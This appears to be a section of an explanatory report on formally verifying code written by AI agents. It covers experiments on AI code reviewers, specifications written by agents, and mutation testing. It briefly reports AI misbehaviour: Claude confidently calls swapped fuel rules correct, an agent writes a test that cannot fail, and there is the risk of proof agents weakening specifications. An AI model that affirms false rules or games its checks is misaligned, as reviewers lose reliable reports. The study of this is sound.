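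In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that the definitions a proof relies on are its weak point. A person can confirm a failed test by looking at the bug report, but a proof makes a claim about every input, and a mistake in one definition can undermine that whole claim. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proven properties instead.

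The tools can also have faults. The Ethereum Foundation points out that Lean translates the statement people read into a simpler language before checking it. A fault in the translation could not make Lean accept a false statement, but could make it check a different statement from the one intended. Other software that a proved program relies on can fail too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory errors, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, and one was in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

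Tests can help check whether a formal description matches the program it describes. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents rewrote functions from CPython, the main implementation of Python, in Lean. Each Lean version was compared with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any proofs were attempted, because a valid proof about an inaccurate version would not have applied to the real program.

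### Whether a reviewer needs a reference outside the code

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports three small experiments in support of its argument, discussed earlier, about reviewers without a separate statement of intent. For each experiment, Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short functions. AI reviewers read each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran scenarios, which are tests in nearly plain English that state a starting situation, an action and the required result.

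In one experiment, the bugs were common programming mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found all of them every time. In another, the bugs broke rules specific to particular trades. Claude found three of those bugs in every run and a fourth in four out of five runs. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that is wrong only by the conventions of the bond market. The last experiment used four AI products and more obscure rules.

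| Subject of the rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ships' identification numbers | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity charges | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

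The fuel code had the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. In all five runs, Claude stated the swapped times as the official rule and said the code was correct.

The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them to target those bugs, so this result was close to guaranteed. A programmer who does not know the fuel rule would leave it out of the specification or get it wrong there too. The experiments therefore do not show that specifications written in advance catch more bugs than AI review.

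They do support the narrower claim that a reviewer needs an outside reference when the code depends on a rule the reviewer does not know. For common mistakes, what a model learned in training serves as that reference, which helps explain how Claude Opus 5 found 72% of the known bugs in CRBugBench without a formal specification. But no model could have learned whether this particular shop keeps the delivery charge. Zietsman notes that a public experiment cannot test rules from unpublished company policies, but a company could run one on its own code.

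### When an agent writes both the specification and the code

The specifications in the project with the 123 libraries came from existing tests. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, but a shop's refund rules have to come from somebody who knows the shop.

If the same agent writes the specification and the code, one misunderstanding can appear in both, just as it can in an agent's explanation of its own code. For example, an agent that thinks payments/card takes dollars, when it takes cents, might specify and then prove that the card company receives the number staff typed. The correct rule is that the number sent must be 100 times the number of dollars typed. A manager who cannot read code could approve that sentence, but somebody would still have to check that the formal version matches it. Even complicated systems can have short rules. category.xyz describes a proof for a blockchain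 whose main rule is that any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fee.

Agents can propose rules themselves, with mixed results. Maaz and colleagues had an agent infer rules for more than 100 Python packages and test them. Of 50 bug reports they checked by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. In one case, the agent assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The package's maintainers replied that other weekdays were intended for some years in the older Julian calendar. The agent also once wrote a test that could not fail because the surrounding code suppressed every error, but it noticed this when it reviewed its work. These results come from 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

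For the Signal proofs, Chaudhuri and colleagues had people guide the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification, so the proof-writing agents could not make their task easier by weakening the specification. This check does not help if people approve the wrong specification.

Approving test scenarios could also become a bottleneck. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which AI wrote scenarios from task descriptions in under five minutes, often saving a developer a full day per feature. The developer then has to review the scenarios, and if agents produce hundreds of them, people may approve them as readily as they approve permission requests.

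Zietsman recommends mutation testing, a low-effort safeguard in which a tool deliberately breaks the code in many small ways and checks whether the tests fail. If the sorting function is changed to return an empty list and every test still passes, a rule is missing. People then need to look only at the changes that passed every test. The method finds gaps in a specification, but it cannot show whether the shop wants the rules already in it.

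Formal methods can be a good way to find bugs even without a reliable specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's coding agent had Claude formalise some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests with fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer does verification work, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not show whether the code is correct. People still have to choose what to specify and which assumptions to make.

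### What resists specification

Zietsman sorts the defects that a specification can miss into five groups. Nobody has tested the scheme on real bugs, but it is useful for separating rules that nobody has written yet from qualities that are hard to write down.

| Why the specification misses it | Refund example | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the rule | The monthly sales report ignores partial refunds | Adding the rule |
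| There are too many combinations | Refunds with every mix of discount, gift card and currency | Property-based tests |
| It depends on conditions while the program runs | Refunds slow down when part of the network fails | Monitoring the live system |
| It concerns the structure of the code | The delivery rule exists in two places, and somebody may later change only one | Automatic design rules, then review |
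| The specification itself is wrong | The shop never wanted to keep the delivery charge | Staff and customers using the feature |

Teams can overcome some of these limits. For example, once a team has agreed to keep the delivery rule in one file, a tool can enforce that. A reviewer is more useful for unwritten design decisions, such as a half-finished move from an old way of organising the code to a new one.

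Keles expects the parts of a program closest to its users to be the hardest to verify. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat: engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, but no formula defines a comfortable seat. In the refund feature, a proof could establish that the customer receives exactly the amount that staff typed, but not that staff understand whether to include the delivery charge. The shop would learn that by watching a few of them use the form.
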